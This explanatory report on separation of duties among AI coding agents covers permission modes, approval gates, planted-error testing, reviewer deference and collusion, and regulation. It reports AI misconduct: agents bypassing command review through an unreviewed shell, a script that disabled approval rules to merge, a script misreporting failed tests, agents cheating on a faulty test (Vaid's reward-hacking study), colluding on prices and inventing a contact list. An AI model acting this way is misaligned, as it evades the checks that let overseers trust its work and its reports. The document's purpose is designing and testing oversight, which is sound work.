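| OpenCode, planning | 537 | 537 | 1.00 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 79 | 1.86 |
| Gemini CLI, default with model review | 552 | 11 | 2.84 |
| Gemini CLI, few confirmations | 552 | 545 | 1.01 |
| Gemini CLI, few confirmations with model review | 552 | 11 | 1.99 |
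| Gemini CLI, planning | 76 | 69 | 1.09 |

Giving Codex full access adds only two to the outcomes it can produce. The main effect is to remove the user's involvement, so the assistant can bring about all 599 outcomes alone.

OpenCode's planning mode does not separate duties, because it stops the main agent from using the built-in file editor but leaves it a command line that can edit the same files. Google's Gemini CLI removes the command line in its planning mode, which cuts the number of reachable outcomes from 552 to 76. With model review switched on, Gemini CLI also needs a second model's approval for almost every outcome, though 11 finish before the review takes place. The review raises the average number of parties needed for an outcome by nearly one, but doesn't change what the tool can do.

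Rules about particular commands may add less separation than they seem to, because review adds a second party only if every route to the outcome requires it. Codex sends some deletion commands for review, but the assistant can open a command session that needs no review and type the same command there. It can therefore delete files inside the project folder on its own, though the sandbox still blocks it from deleting files elsewhere without approval. OpenCode has a similar gap and no sandbox, so one agent can delete files outside the folder without involving the user.

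### A second holder or a required partner

Adding an agent can leave the number of parties needed unchanged or raise it. The authority scores show which has happened.

| Arrangement | Minimal coalitions | Authority | Parties needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acts alone | {A} | A: 1 | 1 |
| B can also act alone | {A}, {B} | A: 1, B: 1 | 1 |
| R must approve what A does | {A, R} | A: 1/2, R: 1/2 | 2 |

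Adding a second holder leaves A's score at 1, while requiring a partner halves it to 0.5. Each helper that Codex starts has the same score as the main assistant, 0.764, so with five helpers there are six parties that can each do 318 things alone. OpenCode's helper for exploring code scores 0.896, the same as the agent that builds things.

The same agent can be a required partner for some outcomes and able to bring about others alone. In one Codex mode, a model called the Guardian replaces the user as approver. The Guardian is a required partner for 279 outcomes and can bring about another 134 by itself, most of them file reads. Its authority is therefore (279/2 + 134)/599 = 0.457, about twice the user's.

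### One leftover right

In the best plan for the software team, agent 1 writes, agent 2 tests and deploys, agent 3 reviews and agent 4 audits. The gate deploys only versions that have passed the tests and that agent 3 has approved. Changing the live invoicing program therefore requires agents 1, 2 and 3.

Suppose somebody let agent 2 edit files directly on the live server during an emergency last month, and nobody revoked the permission afterwards. Agent 2 can now put its own code there without going through the gate.

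| | Smallest group that can change the live program | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the leftover right | Agents 1, 2 and 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| With it | Agent 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This outcome now requires one party instead of three. The reviewer no longer has any authority over it, although the reviewer's permissions haven't changed. A check of role assignments would still pass, as with the Deployer role that gained the right to review.

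Whether the test finds this depends on how the team words the outcome. Three agents are still needed if the outcome is "a new version goes through the gate", but one agent is enough if it is "different code runs on the live server".

With four agents there are only 15 groups, so the team can test whether each group can produce each outcome in a copy of the system, starting with single agents. Any group that contains a successful one needs no further test. A successful attempt proves that the group can produce the outcome, but a failed one may only mean that the tester overlooked a route, so the team should read a result of "three parties" as "at most three".

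Chen and colleagues also weight all outcomes equally, so reading a log counts as much as wiping a disk. They count a reviewer as a party whether or not it pays attention. Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests, according to a figure cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), but Chen and colleagues would give the same score to a user who approved every request.

### Checking the records of real changes

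A team can also check whether its rules held for changes it has already merged. Manji wrote a program that reads GitHub's records and checks whether someone other than the author approved the exact final version of each change before the merge. It also checks whether the required test on that version had passed by then.

All 263 changes in the October period passed. In the five days before, when the rule already applied but agents could suspend it, only 41 of 59 merges passed. One script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged a change and restored the setting ten seconds later. The account that agents used for approvals could also switch the rule off, which was a leftover permission in a working company. A merge script also recorded four changes as having passed their tests, when the tests had failed for three and had not started for the fourth.

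The check should cover every branch that matters to the team. On 14 October an agent merged seven changes into working branches in 58 seconds, and six of them had neither a valid approval nor a finished test. Bashi AI's rule did not cover those branches, but the combined change got a fresh approval and test before it reached the main code.

None of this shows who made a decision. The records can't show whether anyone looked at the changes behind the 71 approvals. The same problem affects research that counts reviews by account. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) describes a project where 220 of 283 changes by agents carry a comment from a maintainer's account stating that AI agents wrote the review. On 162 of those 220, it is the only comment from anyone other than the author. Manji recommends giving agents separate accounts and counting only approvals from a list of people.

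### Planting known errors

To test the reviewer's behaviour, someone outside the team puts known errors into otherwise good changes and sends them through the normal queue. That person keeps a list of these changes and their planted errors, and the gate blocks every change on the list from being deployed. The reviewer should not be able to tell these changes from ordinary ones.

Suppose the reviewer stops 45 of 60. That is 75%, but another 60 might have given a different result. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for the true rate:

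(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.75, n = 60 and z = 1.96, the interval is (0.782 ± 0.114) ÷ 1.064, or about 63% to 84%. The reviewer may be missing anywhere from about one error in six to more than one in three. If it stopped 180 of 240 errors, the interval would narrow to between 69% and 80%. A perfect score on a short test is weak evidence, because a reviewer that stops 20 out of 20 errors could still be missing 16% of errors overall.

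The team should count the changes the reviewer blocked rather than its comments. At Bashi AI, one engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure first. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

The test should also include changes without a planted fault, to measure false alarms. It also helps to check that the reviewer blocked each faulty change for the right reason. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, the reviewer's explanation identified the planted fault in 99.5% of 3,643 correct rejections. Rejections for the wrong reason were therefore rare in that study, though they may be more common in changes that touch many files.

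Song counted any finding that matched no planted error as a false alarm, even if it correctly described an existing fault. A person should check a sample of these unmatched findings before they count against the reviewer.

The choice of errors matters most when testing a reviewer. *PROBE* (2026) asked ten models to search whole programs for bugs, and the best model found 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. Most of the models' other findings were also real bugs, but they tended to be local faults such as wrong arithmetic, while maintainers more often fixed incomplete handling of inputs and errors in the parts of a program that other programs use. A test that uses only arithmetic errors would therefore overstate the reviewer's ability to find the kinds of bugs that maintainers fix.

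Suppose 40 of the 60 planted errors are arithmetic slips and 20 are misreadings of the ticket, such as rounding tax on each line instead of on the total. If the reviewer stops 38 slips and 7 misreadings, its overall score is still 75%, but it misses 13 of the 20 misreadings. The team should therefore report the score for each kind separately. It should copy the planted errors from faults that have reached customers, including some of the writer's own, as in the test for choosing a reviewer.

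### Approving each other's work

Agents can pass the authority test and still act as one party, most simply when two of them approve each other's changes. At Bashi AI, engineers' accounts gave the only valid approval for 185 changes that the lead's agents had opened, and the lead's account did the same for 71 changes from the engineers. This is hard to avoid in a company with three engineers, and it doesn't show that anyone was lenient.

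A team can plant errors in agents' work to test whether a reviewer is independent. Suppose agents 1 and 3 review each other's work, and agent 3 also reviews agent 2's. Agent 3 stops 30 of 40 planted errors in agent 2's changes but only 16 of 40 in agent 1's. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The team can then repeat the test with the agents' names removed from the changes. If the gap disappears, agent 3 was treating agent 1 differently. If it remains, it is more likely that the two agents reason alike, and the team can fix this by assigning agent 1 a different reviewer.

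### Deferring to an earlier conclusion

A reviewer may also give up a correct judgement because another agent has already reached a different one. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with the evidence needed to answer them, and compared their answers with and without a message from an agent that had worked on the question earlier. The models could answer 2,667 questions correctly alone, but got 297 of these (11%) wrong after seeing the message. The figure was 32% in the worst combination of model and task. In 77 of the 82 reversals the researchers examined, the model had copied the other agent's wrong answer.

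Several obvious remedies failed. The models still switched when the prompt labeled the message as unverified tool output, with instructions to put the evidence first, and when they had given their own answer before reading the message. Removing wrong messages recovered part of the loss, but removing correct ones lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on the questions they concerned.

When several agents agree on a wrong answer, they can lead others to adopt it. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), 56.8% of initially wrong answers changed to the wrong answer that all the other agents gave. When the other agents disagreed among themselves, the figure was 20.7%. Reviewers that read each other's verdicts can therefore share more errors than their training alone would cause.

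In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six models rate the same answers with and without the discussion that preceded them. Seeing the discussion shifted the ratings in different directions for different judges, so a team cannot correct for this by making every judge a little stricter.

The team can measure deference by running the planted-error test twice, once with only the ticket and the code, and once with a note from another agent that the change looks fine. If the reviewer stops 45 of 60 planted errors without the note and 30 with it, the note led it to miss 15 more. In normal work, the system should record the reviewer's verdict before showing it any others, and keep that first verdict even if the reviewer later revises it. Keeping the first verdict matters because answering first did not prevent deference in the models that Gong and colleagues tested.

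### A supervisor who can be bought

A supervisor may defer to a worker without having a motive to do so. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985 working paper; final version 1986) explains what happens when the supervisor does have a motive. In the paper's example, an owner hires a worker to make parts and a supervisor to inspect a sample of them. The owner cannot judge the parts and relies on the supervisor's report.

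If the owner can see every payment, the owner can pay the supervisor a fixed wage, which leaves the supervisor no reason to lie, and pay the worker less when the report is bad. But suppose the worker can secretly bribe the supervisor, and a bad report would cost the worker $100. Any bribe below $100 leaves both of them better off, so they will agree on a good report.

Changing the supervisor's pay does not solve this. The two will choose whichever report earns them the most money in total and split it, so the report depends on the pay scheme rather than the quality of the parts. In this extreme case, the owner learns nothing and would do better not to hire a supervisor. The owner can avoid this if there is some later sign of quality, such as customer complaints, by tying the supervisor's pay to it. Similarly, the software team can score a reviewer on faults found later in changes it approved.

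Tirole argues that the bribe is usually a favour rather than money. Workers avoid making trouble for a lenient foreman, and defence contractors hire officials they have dealt with. Since no court enforces such bargains, they depend on the two parties meeting again. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a bargain in which the supervisor stops looking. Planted errors expose both kinds of collusion, and the logs help to tell them apart by showing whether a reviewer that approved a faulty change never opened the file or ran the failing test and approved the change anyway.

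Agents have no wages, but one agent can approve another's change in return for approval of its own. To make this trade, the agents would need to remember each other and gain something from getting changes approved, for example because their training rewarded it.

Agents can also collude without making an agreement. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), between three and eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Copies of one model also often make the same choice without coordinating. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of code exactly the same name. The agents in the pricing experiment were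 sellers, not reviewers, so the results show that collusion is possible but not how often reviewers do it.

### Cheating that spreads

The largest study of bad conduct spreading between coding agents is Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit a particular test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. Agents that cheated usually made the program return the wrong answer for that one test.

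When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of their teammates' earlier work, in which each program was labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a cheating program labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Much of this came from the word "accepted". Even with an empty file, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that the system accepted any code that passed the tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

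In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat used it themselves. The reviewer blocked the faulty code, but the rejected cheats stayed in a shared file where other agents could see them. Vaid suggests testing whether removing them from the file would help.

The results depend heavily on the model. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% for that model and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated. The researcher planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task had a test that honest work could not pass. Few real tickets have such a test, so the 94% is not a forecast for an ordinary team.

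A shared record, such as a codebase, can undermine separation of duty by making agents less independent even if they have never exchanged a message. Suppose the tester on the invoicing team enters a wrong expected total, and one writer passes the test by hard-coding that total for that invoice. If the change is merged, other writers that read the code may do the same elsewhere. As one of its planted errors, the team can give a writer a test that no correct program can pass and see whether the writer reports it.

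### Rotation, random assignment and limits on contact

Tirole's analysis favours short relationships, and his examples are officials who move between posts, outside consultants, and anonymous journal referees. The best field evidence for rotation comes from inspections of factories' working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Audit teams reported fewer violations at suppliers they had visited before, and also when the supplier paid for the audit. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014), a summary of this research, treats the repeat-visit result as support for rotating auditors. The comparison is observational, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

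Teams with less experience or training also reported fewer violations, which suggests that rotation could backfire if it replaces a familiar auditor with a novice. This is much less of a problem for agents, because a fresh instance is as skilled as the one it replaces and lacks only its predecessor's knowledge of the project. Vaid's results give some support for replacing agents. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. The rotation is limited, however, if the new instance reads the same shared file as the old one.

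Random assignment stops an agent from choosing a friendly reviewer. It was part of a set of reforms that made auditors in Gujarat far more truthful, though that experiment cannot isolate its effect. If two of the five eligible reviewers would approve anything from agent 1, a random draw picks one of them 40% of the time. If the program draws two different reviewers and both must approve, the chance of drawing both of them is 2/5 × 1/4, or 10%. The program has to make the draw itself and must not draw again after a rejection.

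Drawing reviewers at random does not correct a weakness that all five share. Mixing agents more widely might even spread bad habits. Vaid placed one cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Cheating spread to 34% of agents when the links were random and 26% when they formed tight clusters, though the experiment was too small to establish that the difference was real. The team can draw reviewers at random without letting every writer read every other writer's work.

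Limiting contact stops agents from bargaining or being swayed by each other's conclusions, but the pricing experiment shows that agents can coordinate through anything they can all see. Limiting contact also blocks useful messages. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 30% after three rounds when honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. In smaller teams, one cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning cut that to 12 of 80, and two warnings cut it to 2.

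Warnings worked much better before the system had labelled the cheat as accepted. With the label, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% without it. The software team should therefore hide other agents' opinions of a change from its reviewer until the reviewer has decided, but let any agent report a faulty test to everyone immediately. It should also label a change "accepted" only after the change has passed tests that the writer has not seen.

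## Deciding how much separation to require

Separate credentials, independent reviewers and planted errors all take time and money, and most of a software team's work isn't worth protecting that heavily. These controls make more sense for payments, because money sent to the wrong account may never be recovered, than for help pages, where a spelling mistake can wait until a customer complains.

### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

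The team can sort actions by how much harm they could do and whether the team could undo them.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Little harm** | No review, as when an agent edits its own working copy | A fixed rule, such as allowing deletions only in a folder of temporary files |
| **Serious harm** | A reviewing agent, as for a new tax calculation that the team can switch off before any invoices go out | A reviewing agent and a person, as for sending the month's invoices or deleting customer records |

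The heavier safeguards add to the lighter ones, so a release that a person approves must still pass the gate's fixed rules. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, suggests a similar division, with automated policy handling low-risk, reversible actions and a person being asked about actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or uncertain. External actions are included because an organisation cannot by itself take back data or a commitment once another organisation has it. For example, the team can restore the old invoicing program in a minute, but that does not take back invoices already sent.

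The agent requesting an action should not classify its risk, since it could describe a dangerous change as a minor one. The approval gate can classify the request using facts it can check, such as which files a change touches. Limits also have to apply to totals. If only refunds above $1,000 need a person's approval, an agent can pay out $9,000 without one by issuing ten refunds of $900. Any action the rules do not cover should require a person's approval until somebody has classified it.

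### What a reviewer is worth

Whether a reviewing agent pays for itself depends mostly on what a serious error costs. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a month, 1% of them are seriously wrong, and each serious error costs $5,000. Review by an agent costs $0.25 per change, about what Claude's review added per task in Xiang and colleagues' experiment. The agent catches 60% of the serious errors but wrongly holds 5% of the good changes, and each false alarm costs $20 of somebody's time.

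- Errors caught: 1,000 × 1% × 60% = 6, which saves $30,000
- Review fees: 1,000 × $0.25 = $250
- False alarms: 990 × 5% × $20 = $990

The reviewer therefore saves $30,000 a month at a cost of $1,240. If a serious error costs only $50, the same six catches save $300, and the team loses $940 a month by having a reviewer. The reviewer breaks even when a serious error costs about $207 ($1,240 ÷ 6). False alarms make up four-fifths of the cost, so a reviewer that was free to run but raised twice as many false alarms would cost more overall.

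Now suppose the reviewer shares many of the writer's errors, and its catch rate falls by half, to 30%. The costs stay the same.

| Cost of one serious error | Net monthly gain at 60% | Net monthly gain at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $28,760 | $13,760 |
| $300 | $560 | −$340 |
| $50 | −$940 | −$1,090 |

If each error costs $300, the shared errors turn a small gain into a loss. If each costs $5,000, even the weaker reviewer is well worth having, but it misses seven faulty changes a month instead of four.

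The same method works for adding a person. After the better reviewer finishes, about 945 changes remain, four of them faulty. If a person takes $10 of time to read each one and catches half of the faults, the team spends $9,450 to save $10,000, which is hardly worthwhile. After the weaker reviewer, the person would catch three or four of the seven remaining faults and save about $17,500. These estimates assume the person is attentive. At the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's test of command approvals, reading all the changes left after the better reviewer would save only about $2,700.

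The result is different if the changes are sorted first. If 100 of them affect payments and contain two of the four remaining faults, having a person read only those 100 costs $1,000 and catches one fault, worth $5,000.

These sums cover mistakes, whose rate the team can estimate from past changes. Attacks that hijack the writer have no such monthly rate, and an attacker would choose the most harmful change available, not an average one. Keeping the deployment key away from the writer costs almost nothing per change, so the team should do it even where a reviewing agent is not worth its fee, and let the gate deploy any change that passes its fixed rules.

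### The case for a single agent

The calculation leaves out any harm that splitting the roles does to the work. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes an experiment with separate agents for planning, writing, testing and reviewing software. The agents used more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on coordination than on the work. Anthropic compares this to a game of telephone, in which every handover loses some detail. It recommends that the agent writing a feature also handle its tests, an arrangement that the software team's conflict matrix forbids.

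Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give the point about handovers a mathematical form. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent has in its context, and M a message that one agent writes from C for the next. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary of the ticket cannot contain more information about the right rounding rule than the ticket and the rest of the context did. An agent that makes perfect use of C can therefore do at least as well as one that receives only M.

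In tests on questions that take several steps to answer, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best team design 38.0% when both had 500 tokens for reasoning. The scores were close, but the team's extra complexity did not improve its result. Teams scored higher at 100 tokens, where the models hardly reasoned. Some of the success of teams elsewhere may come from using more tokens. Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on a test of finding obscure facts online.

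Coding agents also coordinate badly. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents, each adding one feature to the same program, with one agent adding both. Across 652 tasks, pairs succeeded about 30% less often on average. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half the single agent's rate. Letting the agents exchange messages reduced clashes between their edits but did not raise their success rate. Some agents broke promises to their partners, and others redid work their partners had warned them about.

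*When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) describes an experiment involving a mistake much like the one in the tax-rounding ticket. Agents had to build an eight-step invoice calculation, and each saw the specification only for its own steps. Teams of two and of four succeeded in nine runs out of ten. Teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten. Every failure was over whether to round at each step or once at the end, a question at the boundary between the work of the agent calculating tax and that of the agent formatting the invoices. The agents discussed rounding in every run but never settled it. In the wider study, naming one agent as coordinator did not reliably improve results.

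The failure also shows how working in a team can make responsibility unclear, since neither agent owned the rounding rule. Reid and colleagues note that some failures have no decisive step, because the harm comes from many actions that were each reasonable. They also describe four agents organising an event, one of which invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for it for four days, while people repeatedly told them there was no such list.

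Teams of agents use more tokens than single agents and often take longer. Anthropic's teams typically used three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, found that total token use kept rising as teams grew to 32 agents. Their own design, with specialised roles and a coordinator, produced work of competitive quality and used about as many tokens as other team designs, but took longer to finish.

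One capable agent in a tight sandbox therefore looks both safer and cheaper to run. It has one set of credentials to protect and one log to read, and an attacker has no messages between agents to tamper with. In Jing's tests, the sandbox stopped most of the attacks that got past the divided roles. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) explains that if every agent in a team runs on the same model, a single agent can play all the roles in turn and reuse its stored computation.

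### Keeping the work whole and dividing the authority

The objection is much stronger against dividing the writing of a change than against having someone else approve the result. Khatua and colleagues had two agents edit overlapping code at once, and Destefanis and Aste split one calculation into as many as eight pieces. Neither experiment added an independent reviewer with the full specification, who might well have noticed the disagreement over rounding.

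The largest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the kind of work matters more than the number of agents. It tested nine models alone and in four team designs, with the same tools and matched limits on computation.

| Task | Single agent succeeded | Teams succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | About 55% to 63.1% |
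| Fixing reported software problems | 52.2% | 44.4% to 51.1% |
| Step-by-step planning in a game | 56.8% | 17.0% to 34.6% |

Financial analysis divides into questions that agents can research in parallel. In the planning game, each step depends on the last, so agents wasted effort coordinating. The teams used 58% to 515% more tokens than the single agent. For software, the single agent and the best team differed by about one percentage point, and each model and design attempted only 20 problems, so the difference could easily be due to chance. These comparisons also used old models, and newer ones may coordinate better.

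Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is a rough guide at best, because on a set of office tasks the single agent scored 62.9% and one team design scored 66.4%.

Tran and Kiela's inequality does not count against using a separate reviewer either, because it applies to an agent that knows only what another agent passed on. A reviewer that reads the ticket itself and runs the program on known invoices gets information that the writer's context never contained. Tran and Kiela also note that real models make poor use of long or cluttered contexts, and that teams can catch up with single agents when this happens. A single agent that plays every role in one conversation reviews its own work under the conditions that produce self-attribution bias.

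Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, used to advise developers to rely on a single agent by default. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that the company now gets good results by letting only one agent write and having others advise it. Its reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs per change Devin writes, about 58% of them severe, and works best when it has not seen the writer's context. These are the vendor's own figures, and they don't include a false-alarm rate. The two agents sometimes go through several rounds, which Yan admits can take a while.

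Anthropic also found that a separate verifier works consistently well, because it can test a program without knowing how the writer built it. Anthropic warns mainly about verifiers that declare success after running one or two tests, so the verifier's instructions should require the complete set of tests.

A sandbox limits where an agent can act but does not check whether a permitted action is correct. An agent with permission to deploy can deploy the wrong rounding rule without leaving its sandbox.

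The software team should therefore let one agent plan and write the whole change, including tests for its own use. A separate tester, working from the ticket, should supply the only tests that count towards approval, and the gate should keep the deployment key. This preserves most of the context that Anthropic worries about losing, while still preventing the writer from approving or releasing its own work.

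### Emergencies and small teams

If the invoicing program starts double-billing every customer at 2 a.m., while the only person who can approve a release is asleep, waiting for approval would do more harm than acting without it. The simplest answer is to let any one party stop the program but require two to restart it. A mistaken stop delays some invoices, but the team can correct that.

If stopping isn't enough, a named person can use emergency access to release a fix alone. The team should agree the limits beforehand:

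1. The person on call opens the access, and no agent can open it.
2. It covers only the affected program and expires by itself, perhaps after an hour.
3. The system alerts everyone else on the team at once and logs each action where the person using the access cannot edit it.
4. Somebody else reviews the fix the next working day and confirms that the extra permission has gone.

Automatic expiry prevents leftover permissions like the one that let agent 2 bypass the gate in the earlier example. The team should also count how often people use emergency access. If there is an emergency every week, either the program is unreliable or normal approval is too slow.

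A small team without enough people to separate every duty should start with the separations that protect the others. Nobody should be able to approve their own changes or edit the record of what they did. A developer working alone can have an agent on a different model review the code, which will catch some mistakes. But this review doesn't protect against the developer, who controls both agents and can change the reviewer's instructions. For that, the business needs somebody outside the developer's control, such as a bookkeeper with their own access to the invoices and the log.

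If the team cannot separate duties beforehand, it can check the work afterwards. Suppose a faulty release overcharges 500 customers a day by $1 each. Comparing the invoices every night with totals from a separate calculation limits the damage to about $500, while a monthly audit could let it reach $15,000. Such checks suit harm that builds up slowly and the company can repay. They are of little use for harm that cannot be undone, such as an agent sending the customer list to a stranger.

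Random checks are better at catching repeated wrongdoing than a single act. If an outside auditor examines a random 20% of the changes that somebody approved alone, one bad change has an 80% chance of going unexamined. The chance that ten bad changes all go unexamined is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

### What official rules require

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) is the catalogue of safeguards that US federal agencies use. Under control AC-5, on separation of duties, an organisation chooses which duties to separate. It must identify and document these "duties of individuals requiring separation", as The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5* reproduces the wording, and set access rights that support the separation.

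NIST's explanation of the control, which appears in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, refers to dividing functions among "different individuals or roles". A company could argue that two agents with different roles satisfy this, even if they are copies of one model. NIST is firmer in saying that the people who administer access should not also administer audits. In the software team, therefore, whoever grants the agents their permissions should not run the audit.

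Control AC-3(2) covers dual authorisation, which requires two authorised individuals to approve an action before it can go ahead. The organisation again chooses which actions need this. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, and advises weighing the risk of delay when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. The new and revised controls in NIST's August 2025 update to the catalogue were in other areas.

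Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act is stricter and much narrower. It applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database, so it does not cover an invoicing program. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027.

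In a report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues include separation of duties among the established practices that organisations should extend to AI agents. Under this practice, whoever starts an important action cannot also approve it. Reid and colleagues offer a range of possible controls and leave each organisation to choose. The report is not binding, and the government has not committed to acting on it.

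| Text | Two agents on one model | Two agents under one operator |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AC-5 | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| NIST AC-3(2) | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Not addressed, but neither agent could replace one of the two people | Not addressed, and both people may work for the same organisation |
| Reid and colleagues | Warns that they may share blind spots, and suggests using different models | Discusses their risks and controls at length, but sets no test for when they count as separate parties |

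A company that relies on agents to meet AC-5 must therefore write its own definition of a separate party. For the software team, a workable definition would require separate credentials, a reviewer whose instructions the writer cannot edit, and a person's approval for any action that is both harmful and hard to undo. The company should also tell its auditors when the writer and the reviewer share a model or an operator, because auditors cannot learn this from a list of role names.
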